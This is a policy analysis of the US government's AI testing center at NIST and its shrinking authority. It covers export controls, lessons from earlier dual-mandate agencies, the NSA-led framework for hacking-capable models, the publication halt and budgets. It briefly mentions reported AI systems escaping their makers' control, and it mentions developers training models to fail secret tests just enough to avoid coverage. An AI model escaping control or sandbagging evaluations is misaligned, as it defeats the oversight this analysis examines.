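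On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding chip measures to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. The main measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of December 5, Congress had not passed the defense bill.

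The ban would write into law a limit that BIS already applies, so it would mainly stop a Secretary or president from relaxing that limit. Case-by-case sales of the older H200 could continue. Despite his complaint about Megaspeed, Bessent said on November 20 that the older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). He and Lutnick therefore disagreed mainly about policing a suspected smuggler, and much less about whether to sell to China at all.

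### The department as salesman and shareholder

In July 2025 Trump ordered Commerce to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for foreign customers. Commerce chooses which packages to support after consulting other departments, and the government can then offer loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The packages must comply with export controls. But if BIS objects to the chips in a package after the Secretary has endorsed it, the bureau is challenging a decision by the head of its own department.

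A month later the government paid $8.9 billion for about 10 percent of Intel, an American chipmaker, mostly with money that Intel had been due to receive as CHIPS Act grants. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it has little direct control. But it gains when Intel's shares rise. BIS licenses exports by Intel and its competitors, and its decisions can move all of their share prices.

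The financial conflict is probably small for any single license, because a few sales would barely change the value of a company as large as Intel. A rule that favored Intel's factories over foreign ones could matter much more. The arrangement would look better if another department held the shares, though the president would still oversee both departments.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Three earlier agencies with dual mandates ended badly, and critics of Commerce can learn something different from each.

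A 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and licensing reactors. In the mid-1960s, its experts updated an old estimate of the harm a major reactor accident could cause. They found that an accident at one of the larger new reactors could be far worse, and the commission kept the work unpublished until 1973. At hearings in 1972, some of the government's own safety researchers testified that they doubted the commission's assumptions about emergency cooling systems, and several said officials had discouraged them from raising those doubts.

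This is good evidence that the mandate affected safety work, because the commission was hiding information that would have hurt the industry it was promoting. In 1974 Congress split the commission into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an energy research agency, partly for safety and partly because the oil crisis had made legislators want a single agency for energy research. The new regulator inherited many of the old staff, and after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived there.

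This case is the most relevant to the center. The commission's scientists did competent work, but their superiors made bad decisions about what to do with it. The center's scientists also work under officials who want American AI to sell, and the department's orders don't guarantee that an unwelcome finding will reach the public.

### The Federal Aviation Administration

From 1958, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to promote aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet plane caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Oxygen generators that a contractor had packed badly started the fire in a cargo hold with no smoke detectors. Accident investigators had recommended detectors years earlier, but the FAA had decided that the benefits did not justify the cost. Three months before the crash, an internal FAA report had suggested considering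 whether ValuJet should have to requalify for its operating certificate. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in the autumn of 1996.

The link between the FAA's promotional duty and its failure is much weaker here. A regulator without that duty would also have compared the cost of smoke detectors with the lives they might save, and might have made the same mistake. ValuJet had grown very quickly, and the FAA had too few inspectors watching it. The promotional duty may have made officials more reluctant to ground a popular new airline, but the crash investigators did not establish this.

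The FAA still depended on the companies it regulated after it lost the duty to promote aviation. More than two decades later, two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the plane, partly because they understood it better than government engineers did. The center has a similar weakness because it depends on AI companies for access and knowledge, and changing Commerce's mission statement would not fix that.

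### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their revenue and enforced safety rules on their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked oil for almost three months.

The presidential commission that investigated found a direct connection. Drilling brought the government billions of dollars a year, and successive administrations and Congresses had wanted more of it. Officials first considered requiring companies to run formal safety management programs in the early 1990s, but the industry resisted, and the programs stayed voluntary until after the explosion. The agency also had too few trained inspectors and relied heavily on standards that the oil industry had written. Some employees had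 also accepted gifts from oil companies, but that was ordinary misconduct that could have occurred at a purely regulatory agency.

Interior divided the agency's work among three offices, for leasing, safety and revenue, but all three remained under the Secretary of the Interior. Commerce has had a similar arrangement since 1985, with licensing in one bureau and promotion in another, so critics who apply the lesson of 2010 have to explain why the same remedy has not been enough. The best explanation is that the Megaspeed dispute and the H20 reversal took place above the bureau level. Separating the staff protects the daily work of licensing from colleagues who promote the industry, but it does not help when the Secretary makes the decision.

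The H200 payments make Commerce more like the old Minerals Management Service than it has ever been. The government takes a quarter of the price of the H200 sales that BIS approves, much as it collected royalties from the oil wells that the Service approved. BIS does not keep the money, just as the Service did not keep the royalties, but it has much the same incentive to approve sales as the Service had to approve wells.

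### The case for keeping both jobs together

Defenders of the dual mandate reply that somebody has to weigh security against sales, because a control that is too strict can damage security. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia, they argue, will buy more from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips, while American companies will have less to spend on research. Congress has accepted a version of this argument since 1969, when it first told the government to consider whether buyers could get a product elsewhere.

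Commerce is well placed to weigh security against commercial harm. It can require companies to answer questions about their suppliers, it talks constantly with chipmakers, and its export staff know which foreign products compete with American ones. The Pentagon knows more about weapons but would have less reason to notice that a rule was ruining an American supplier. A licensing agency that cared only about security might write rules so broad that companies and allies would work to evade them, as happened to some extent with the AI Diffusion Rule.

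This is a strong argument for giving industry an advocate, but a weaker one for letting the department that advocates for industry make the final decision. When Commerce and the Pentagon disagree about a license, each has to give reasons, and a higher official can compare them. Nobody else learns how much sales influenced the decision if the Secretary of Commerce weighs the same considerations alone. The market-share argument also depends on China's cooperation. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 even after Washington allowed it, because they did not want the dependence that Lutnick had described.

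A reasonable compromise would leave BIS at Commerce but let other departments force a decision. If two of them asked Commerce to add a company to the Entity List, for example, it could have 30 days to list the company or send the dispute to the president. That would have forced a decision in the Megaspeed dispute months earlier and kept the department's knowledge of the supply chain.

### Whether BIS uses the center's tests

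Having both agencies in the same department should help BIS learn from the center. BIS restricts chip exports largely to preserve the American lead in AI, so it could use the center's estimates of how many months Chinese models are behind to judge whether its rules are working.

There is little public evidence that BIS has used the center's evaluations. The Wilson Center's August audit found no public record of how agencies use them. The November rule sets its threshold by chip speed, without reference to what a model trained on the chips could do. Commerce promised in 2025 that BIS and the center would coordinate, and BIS may consult the center privately.

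The estimates would be hard to use alone. A shorter lag could mean that the controls had failed, that Chinese engineers had found ways to do more with fewer chips, or that they had copied American models' answers. BIS would need to know which chips the developers had used and how many. Its investigators are better able to find that out than the center's testers, which is a good reason for the two to work together.

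### Letting test results move the limits

Gupta and Reddie would make the connection automatic. They argue that limits on computing power are a poor substitute for measuring danger. Some military uses of AI need neither a frontier model nor a restricted chip. The Ukrainian military uses small AI models on Nvidia boards about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200, and a Chinese dataset exists for training software to find the radars and missile launchers on American destroyers.

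In outline, their plan would require chipmakers seeking licenses for new hardware to let the government test it, and companies with large private datasets would provide samples. Independent researchers would use this hardware and data to build the most capable systems they could, on a secure, isolated part of the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that gives researchers access to computing. The center would design and run the tests, specifying the data, scoring method, conditions and hardware for each. A hacking test, for instance, might measure whether a system could write working attacks on flawed software, and how long it took on ordinary chips.

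Under Gupta and Reddie's proposal, Commerce would have to update its export thresholds immediately if the tests showed that a group of mid-range chips was enough for something dangerous, such as finding software flaws automatically. They also want the tests to be independent of the companies, with published methods and a way for outsiders to challenge them.

The proposal would give the center's work legal consequences without making NIST a regulator, much as Congress did with the toy safety standard. It would also force the government to name the dangers it feared. But a test could show that a limit was wrong without showing what to replace it with. Suppose 50 gaming cards were enough for a dangerous hacking system. A threshold low enough to cover gaming cards would be nearly impossible to enforce, since people around the world already own millions of them. Officials might instead conclude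 that controlling chips could not prevent that danger, and that they should spend the money on fixing software.

Gupta and Reddie's examples are also weaker evidence against the existing controls than they suggest. Limits on data-center chips are meant to slow the training of the largest models and reduce how many copies China can run, both of which depend heavily on computing power. They were never likely to keep small models off drones. Gupta and Reddie accept that computing power is relevant, so the best use of their tests might be to add controls or defenses for specific dangers while keeping the chip limits for their narrower purpose.

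The automatic update is the riskiest part of the plan. Chipmakers would put intense pressure on the center if its tests could close a market worth billions of dollars, and the center would be in the same position as Allen Astin's bureau when other agencies acted on its battery tests. Gupta and Reddie's plan would keep the testers separate from AI companies but still under the Secretary who promotes those companies' exports. It would be safer to require BIS to respond publicly to each finding within a fixed time and explain any decision to leave the threshold unchanged, so that the center could report its findings without also deciding which sales to block.

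## Testing authority moves toward the NSA and the White House, 2026

In 2026 two directors left the center, and it lost much of its authority over the models that most worried the government. In June President Trump let the NSA decide which models needed special handling because of their hacking ability. By the autumn, White House officials had reportedly begun to supervise some of the center's senior staff, though the center kept testing throughout.

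### A dismissal and three new agreements

The administration hired a director for the center in April and fired him within days, according to ABC News. Chris Fall replaced him. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage the center: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this account to a senior Commerce official who spoke to the news site The Information in October. It may well be true, but a Commerce official had an obvious reason to present the White House's involvement as Lutnick's own idea.

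In early May the center still looked like the government's main AI tester. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies may take part in the tests, and developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none.

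By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that companies had not released. It had published at most five reports on individual models, so most of its findings were known only to officials and the companies.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, meaning rooms and networks open only to people with security clearances. A classified test can use attack methods known to the NSA but not to the public. But the developer may need engineers with clearances to learn why its model failed, and the center cannot publish a classified result unless the agency that classified it agrees.

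### The order of June 2

Four weeks later Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which put other agencies in charge of judging which models had the most dangerous hacking abilities. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) noted that the order's text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on May 22. The administration had therefore worked out the new division of labor within 17 days of the center's announcement and about two months before Fall resigned, so the center's troubles that summer cannot explain why the NSA got the lead.

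The aim is to give defenders a head start. A model that can find flaws in software is useful to a bank that wants to repair its systems, and just as useful to a thief who wants to break into them. Section 3 of the order, whose text appears in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a process that would work roughly as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of Homeland Security, build a classified test of hacking ability.
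2. A model that passes a threshold on this test becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are still working on would qualify.
3. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then gives it to "trusted partners", chosen together with the government, who can use it to find and repair weaknesses in important systems.
5. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses.

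Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to fix first. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury is an unusual choice to lead work on AI, but it already helps banks defend against hackers.

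Commerce has only a small part in the process:

| Job under section 3 | Who does it | Commerce's part |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified test | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted, through NIST's director |
| Decide which models are covered | The NSA's director | Not named |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with developers | Consulted, through NIST's director |
| Examine a covered model before partners get it | "The Federal Government" | Not specified |
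| Choose trusted partners | Developers and "the Federal Government" | Not specified |

In deciding which models are covered, the NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, other Pentagon officials. NIST's director is not on that list. The NSA director's "determination" could refer either to the threshold or to a particular model, but the ambiguity matters little in practice because whoever sets the threshold on a secret test largely decides which models will pass it.

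Under Biden's memorandum of October 2024, the center was supposed to receive other agencies' test results within 30 days and explain them to developers. Trump's order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not require sharing them with NIST. If the NSA decided a model was covered, the center might learn of it from the company.

The order does not name the agency that examines a model during the 30 days, so the center could still take that role. The center already has agreements that give it early access, engineers who know the companies, and permission to work in classified settings. It would be wasteful for the Treasury or CISA to build a second team to do the same job.

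The order also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The center's own agreements remain the main civilian route to early testing for biological and chemical weapons risks.

### Thirty days at most

The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer could comply by handing over its model to the government the day before giving it to partners. The period also ends when partners get the model, not when the public does. If a company planned to give partners a model on October 1 and release it on November 1, the government could have it from September 1 at the earliest. The order would allow testing to continue in October but would not require the company to permit it.

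A skilled team can run its existing tests in a month, as the center did with two Chinese models in July. Building a new test when a model does something unexpected, or repairing the model and retesting it, would probably take longer.

Developers don't have to take part. Under section 3, nothing in the framework authorizes compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short. It adds that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

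The government can still pressure a company outside the framework. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking ability. The limit in section 3 applies only to that section, so the government keeps its other legal powers. A developer deciding whether to volunteer will therefore consider what might happen if it refuses. Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* calls companies in this position "voluntold". The word is too strong for a developer that wants government help with security, but the framework is probably less voluntary in practice than its text suggests.

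This kind of pressure may get more models tested, but it is a bad substitute for a law. A statute would specify what every developer had to provide and when, and a company could challenge an unreasonable demand in court. An informal request gives the government more freedom and the company fewer ways to object, and outsiders may never hear about it.

### A threshold that outsiders cannot see

Keeping the test secret makes sense because developers who knew the questions could train a model to fail just enough of them to avoid being covered, and the questions might reveal how the NSA breaks into computers. But secrecy also keeps developers from knowing whether a model has crossed the threshold. Heise observes that a company could underestimate its own model and release it in breach of its commitment. The order therefore lets developers ask in advance whether a model is covered.

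Some decisions will also be close. Suppose the threshold were 50 percent on a test of 100 independent tasks, and a model's real success rate on tasks of that kind were 47 percent. The standard error would be:

√(0.47 × 0.53 / 100) ≈ 0.05

With an error of about 5 points, the model would reach the threshold by luck about three times in ten. A model whose real rate was 53 percent would miss it about one time in four. The tools and computing time that the testers allowed could affect the result even more.

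NIST would normally publish the uncertainty and let others debate the method. Under this arrangement, the developer may learn only whether its model fell above or below the threshold, and other researchers will not learn even that unless someone discloses it. The agencies could reduce the problem by treating every model near the threshold as covered, which would delay a developer by a few weeks at most.

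On June 5 Trump issued a separate memorandum on AI and national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, he wanted the most advanced models to be "broadly available to national security professionals". He directed the Defense and Energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center to consult Kratsios and work with companies on securing data centers and advanced AI. That work could include joint testing. Commerce again had no leading role, and the NSA was now likely to use the models as well as evaluate them.

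### The halt in publication

Later in June, a news report alleged that the center had been told to stop publishing its evaluations. Members of Congress began asking about this in August. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. ABC News reported that when the Associated Press asked the White House about the center in November, the White House gave a general statement about American leadership instead of specific answers.

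The halt was partial. The center kept publishing assessments of Chinese models until September and released its draft on uplift studies in November, so the Associated Press's statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad.

The center stopped reporting on American models in their own right long before June. Its last such report, on OpenAI's o1, came out in December 2024, so the 2026 order cannot explain the 18 months before it without such a report. The testing agreements are a better explanation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original ones with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing.

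An instruction to stop would still be serious, because it would make a habit mandatory. Commerce gave the standards bureau a similar order during the AD-X2 affair. If the center's staff decided that an unreleased American model was dangerous, the public could learn this only from the center or the developer.

The administration may have had an innocent reason for the halt. In June it was designing a secret test and a new framework, and officials might have wanted to decide what was classified before the center published more hacking results. That would justify a pause of a few weeks, but it would not explain why nobody had set out a policy by November on what the center could publish.

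### Fall's resignation and the missing framework

Fall resigned in July, about three months after taking over. His departure left the center without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST became acting director, and outranked all of the center's previous leaders but also had to run NIST.

One potential advantage of the arrangement is that the same person now runs the center and represents it to the NSA, because Executive Order 14409 requires that Commerce be consulted through NIST's director. A determined director could use both roles to get the center's evidence heard. But temporary leaders usually avoid fights over authority, and in the summer of 2026 the center badly needed a leader willing to take on such a fight.

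The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had until August 1 to finish their test and the voluntary framework. The government did not publish the framework, though secrecy is much harder to justify for it than for the test. American companies and hospitals would learn a great deal about how to take part, and a foreign spy would learn little about hacking, from a document that explained how long the government keeps a model, which agency examines it, how officials choose trusted partners and what happens when they find a problem.

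Public rules are especially important for choosing trusted partners. Early access to the best hacking model could save a bank from an attack and would also help a security company sell its services. If officials helped choose one firm over its rival without published criteria, the loser would have good reason to suspect favoritism, and even a fair choice would be hard to defend.

The framework also has to settle how the government may use the models it receives. The order makes access subject to appropriate limits on "use" and disclosure, and to protection for the developer's intellectual property. The limits on use could bar the NSA from using an unreleased model to attack foreign computers, or merely require it to ask first, but only people who have read the framework know which.

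### Political interference in science

In August the Commerce Department also removed its ban on political interference in science. An earlier case at the department shows that such bans are weak. In 2019 Trump wrongly said that a hurricane threatened Alabama, and local forecasters corrected him. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the Commerce agency that includes the weather service, then issued an unsigned statement criticizing the forecasters. A review found that the agency's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had broken its scientific integrity policy, but he was not punished and returned to lead the agency in 2025.

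The policy at least produced an inquiry and a public finding that the forecasters had been treated badly. A tester at the center whose superior changed a result would now have weaker grounds for a complaint. There is no public sign that the department removed the ban with AI in mind, and many more of its scientists study weather, oceans and fish than AI. But the removal came at a bad time, because the center had just lost its director and Congress was asking why the center had stopped publishing.

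The ban was also not the center's main protection before August, since it did not prevent the reported June instruction and never required the department to publish anything. A rule requiring the center to publish a summary of each evaluation within a set time would protect its findings better than a general ban on interference, because anyone could see when the department had broken the rule.

### Super intelligence and self-policing

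On September 29 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies must use the new term in their reports, websites and other official communications as far as the law allows. The center changed its name soon afterward.

The order did not change what the center or NIST may do. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, and that the new term includes everything in the legal definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so a federal report would use the new term even for a program that forecasts electricity demand.

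This is awkward for an agency whose job is to get people to use words and numbers consistently. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) points out that AI developers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. NIST began updating its AI page the next day, and its *Super intelligence* (2017) now applies the term to the agency's ordinary work on testing, guidelines and standards. If the center ever has to warn that a model is superintelligent in the developers' sense, it will need a different word. Wiley also expects trouble if federal terms diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programs.

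The order's request for new legislation is the part that could have legal effect. Kratsios had 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Wiley expects the change could extend to the laws that authorize NIST's AI standards work. If Congress adopted a definition limited to the most powerful systems, NIST might need separate authority for the image and text software it has tested for years. A definition as broad as the present one would change little except the name.

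Trump also announced an accord with AI companies on September 29. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them. Trump had called for "tremendous self-policing" after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. By November, the administration had still not explained how it would check that companies kept their promises.

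The center already tests the same companies' models, so it would be the obvious body to do the checking. But in 2025 Lutnick dropped models that act on their own from the center's duties, and Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking. No civilian agency therefore had a clear duty to measure the danger involved in the incidents that led to the accord.

Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group coordinates federal policy on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the four members comes from Commerce, although the trade commission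 can take companies to court.

### Who supervises the center

On October 12 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. On November 8 the Associated Press gave a milder account, in which two former officials said the center's staff had recently been asked to report "informally" to a White House office.

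The two accounts are fairly consistent, since an agency can lend employees to a White House office while keeping them on its payroll, and employees can start taking instructions from new supervisors before the organization chart changes. The November account is more recent and comes from people who knew about the talks but had left the government. There is no public sign that the administration has since made the arrangement formal, so as of early December it is best described as informal White House supervision of some senior staff.

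The center is still part of NIST. The Associated Press called it "an independent division of the Commerce Department" but, in the same article, described NIST as its parent and NIST's head as its acting director. NIST also published the center's November draft and is collecting comments on it. No statute or published order has moved the center elsewhere.

The legal position matters because Commerce Secretary Lutnick has authority over NIST's laboratories, while Kratsios and Cairncross have none of their own. If the two White House officials wanted the center to cancel a test and NIST's director refused, they would have to persuade Lutnick or the president to overrule him. In practice, few officials would let a disagreement get that far, because staff who expect the White House to decide their next assignment will usually do as it asks.

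Informal supervision also makes it harder to know whom to blame. Congress can ask NIST's director why the center did not publish a report, and he can truthfully answer that the White House was involved. White House advisers can then decline to discuss what they told the president. A formal transfer would probably have been worse for the center's independence, but it would have been clear who was responsible.

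### Secrecy, coordination and prominence

The best argument for moving authority away from Commerce is that some tests require classified information. A model that can break into an ordinary website may be useless against a well-defended military network, and the NSA knows much more about such networks than NIST does. Biden accepted this argument in 2024 when he assigned the NSA classified tests of models' hacking abilities.

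Secrecy matters most before a model's release and much less afterward. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards. Crash test results don't help anyone cause a crash, but a report that an unreleased model is unusually good at hacking could help thieves choose which company to steal from. Once the model is on sale, attackers can try it themselves, so the government could safely disclose that it had tested the model, for how long, and whether the developer had changed anything as a result.

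The White House said it moved the three officials to improve coordination. A White House official told The Information that problems with Commerce showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Coordination was certainly a problem, since the center had been industry's primary point of contact for testing in May, but by August a developer with a model that was strong at hacking also had to deal with a framework run by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA.

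But the administration caused much of the confusion itself, and the autumn changes added to it. Trump gave Clayton the job of coordinating AI policy on October 4. The plan to put the center's officials under two other people came eight days later, and the Associated Press named neither of them among the members of Clayton's group. The center's staff could now receive requests from NIST, Lutnick, Kratsios, Cairncross and Clayton. The move did not reduce the number of people in charge, which weakens the argument that it would improve coordination.

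Supporters also hope that being closer to Trump would make the center more prominent and perhaps better funded. This is possible, since a unit that senior officials rely on has a better claim to money, and the center's allocation of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. But prominence could also make every finding politically important. An obscure laboratory can report that a popular company's model is dangerous without causing the president much trouble, but his close advisers may first want to know how the stock market will react to such a finding.

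Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result. The more realistic worry is that inconvenient results will never be published, and the center's record gives some support to it. This danger predates White House supervision, because the Secretary of Commerce could already have suppressed a report. Kratsios and Cairncross might even care less than Lutnick about selling American AI abroad, since neither runs the trade administration.

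Relying on that would be unwise, because the center would still face a conflict between promoting the industry and judging its products if it moved to the White House. According to Wiley's summary of his September speech to the United Nations Security Council, Kratsios spoke about testing models but also promoted American AI technology and warned against new international bodies that could restrain innovation.

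### An examiner that writes its own exam

The other main objection is that the NSA helps write the hacking test and then decides which models pass its threshold. Doing both is not wrong in itself. NIST designs and runs its face recognition tests, and few people object, because NIST publishes the method, gives every developer the same test and gains nothing when one company outperforms another.

A covered frontier model could help the NSA both defend American systems and break into foreign ones, so if coverage brings early access, the agency has a reason to set the threshold low. The clearinghouse creates a sharper conflict because when a model finds a flaw in widely used software, defenders want the manufacturer to fix it quickly, but an intelligence agency may want it left unfixed for a while. The government already has a process for several agencies to argue about such cases. Under the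 new order, the NSA also helps decide which flaws to fix first.

NIST relied too much on the NSA's advice once before, when it recommended Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA is even harder to challenge under the present arrangement, because NIST does not have to be consulted about which models are covered.

Nobody has shown that the NSA has misused its new role, and replacing it with the center would be a mistake. The center lacks the NSA's knowledge of real attacks and could not acquire that knowledge on $10 million a year. Giving the center a limited power to check the NSA's work would be more useful. Cleared staff at NIST could retest a random sample of models, including some the NSA had chosen not to cover, and report any disagreement to Congress, in secret if necessary. They could also publish each year how many models the government had examined and how often the two agencies had disagreed.

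Ten models a year would be enough to catch a badly chosen threshold, though not an occasional mistake. If the NSA were wrong about one model in five, a random sample of ten would include at least one error about 89 percent of the time:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If it were wrong about one in fifty, the sample would include an error only about 18 percent of the time. The check would also work only if the center's testers chose the sample themselves and had the same access to the models as the NSA. An executive order could arrange this, but a later order could undo it. Congress could make the check permanent by adding it to the House bill that would put the center into law.

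## Money, facilities and law: could Commerce run a frontier program?

Even a modest job like retesting ten of the NSA's models a year would strain a center with an annual budget of about $10 million. A program to build frontier models would cost far more, and Commerce would also need staff, sites and legal powers for it. The CHIPS program, which NIST hosts, is the best evidence that the department could manage something so large. It committed almost $30 billion to semiconductor companies in a single year, though the companies built the factories themselves.

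### The center's $10 million

For fiscal 2026, Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and up to $10 million of that to the center, according to Federal Budget IQ. The center's British counterpart gets about eight times as much, ABC News reported. House members (2026) asked the appropriations leaders in an April letter to fund NIST's AI work in full the next year.

The administration wants to add $16 million to the center's base budget of $11 million, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. Of the increase, $11 million would pay for faster testing and $5 million for research and published evaluations. With the extra money, NIST would aim to publish eight evaluation reports in fiscal 2027, rather than four, and twelve a year from 2029. Within months of that plan, however, the center was reportedly told to stop publishing.

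The increase would create 34 posts, including ten for AI research and evaluation scientists and two for "senior cyber offense" specialists. Everyone except three support staff would earn either $143,913 or $169,279 a year. Frontier developers often pay several times as much, largely in shares, so the center has to recruit people who want to do public work or plan to return to industry.

NIST's budget counts the center's staff together with its other AI researchers, who filled 93 authorized posts in fiscal 2026. The new employees would cost about $203,000 a year each, including benefits. At that rate, $11 million would pay for at most 54 people, with nothing left for computing, travel or outside help. Experts on loan from other agencies may add to that number.

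The request includes only $1.8 million for equipment. That would buy 45 top Nvidia chips if each costs about $40,000 with its share of the server. The new remote access rule from BIS, which is also part of Commerce, starts to apply at about 760 H200s, so the center's purchase would fall far below what the department considers significant computing power. The center can rent more, and it can test closed models on their developers' servers, but it has to watch its spending whenever it runs a large open-weight model itself.

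Other agencies could help pay. NIST expects about $110 million from them in fiscal 2026 for measurements and technical work, but none of it is for AI. NIST can accept such work when, for example, a private firm or a regulator would have an unavoidable conflict of interest in doing it, and frontier testing fits that description well. The NSA or the Treasury could therefore hire the center to test models under Executive Order 14409, as the military paid the bureau to design fuzes.

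### One part in 20,000

Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to invest up to $205 billion in 2026, Fortune reported in October. The center's budget is a tiny fraction of that:

$10 million / $205 billion ≈ 1/20,500

This comparison makes a tester look weaker than it is. Alphabet's investment pays for data centers that run search, video, email and cloud customers' software as well as train models. Much of the equipment will last for years, whereas the center's $10 million covers one year of operations. More importantly, a tester does not have to train the model. If 10,000 attempts at hacking exercises cost $50 each in computing, the bill would be $500,000, or 5 percent of the center's budget. A tester with ten times the money could run more exercises and hire more specialists, but it would need far less than a developer's budget to find out what the developer's model can do.

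Building is different, and a rough calculation gives an idea of the cost. An H200 running at 40 percent of its full speed of 989 trillion operations per second would perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order, in about 70 million hours. Renting chips at $2.50 an hour would then cost:

70 million × $2.50 = $175 million

One training run at the old threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost almost 18 times the center's annual budget. Newer chips do the same work more cheaply, but the largest training runs have probably far exceeded that threshold. A run ten times as large would cost $1.75 billion at these prices, about twice what the administration requested for all of NIST in fiscal 2027.

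Even this leaves out most of what a developer pays for. Before the final run, researchers train many smaller models to find out which data and methods work, and some of the large runs fail. Afterward, the developer needs computing power to run the model for users and has to start on a successor almost at once. Alphabet's $205 billion therefore matters to anyone building a frontier model, because it indicates how much a competitor can keep spending. A government model whose funding fell behind would soon stop being a frontier model.

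### NIST's shrinking budget

NIST's total budget looks large enough to absorb a bigger center, but much of the money passes through to outside projects that members of Congress chose, known as earmarks. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, separated the earmarks from the rest:

| Millions of dollars | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
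| Laboratory programs | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Programs for manufacturers | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Earmarks | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

The request is less than half of the 2026 total. Excluding earmarks, the cut is 28 percent, and more than half of it comes from ending a program that advises small manufacturers. The House total is much higher than the request because the House would keep that program and restore some earmarks, but NIST's laboratories would get slightly less than the administration asked for.

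AI is the only research area that would get more money. The administration would raise its funding from $56 million to $73 million while cutting quantum science by 32 percent, biotechnology by 35 percent and basic measurement research by about a fifth, compared with the amounts needed to keep pace with inflation. Cybersecurity would lose $4.5 million.

These cuts matter for frontier models because the center borrows from the laboratories around it. It gets help with guidelines from the depleted Information Technology Laboratory, and it needs chemists and biologists who can tell whether a model's answers are right. The main reason to keep the center at NIST is that NIST is good at measurement, and that reason would weaken if the department paid for the center by cutting the rest of NIST.

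### The state of the buildings

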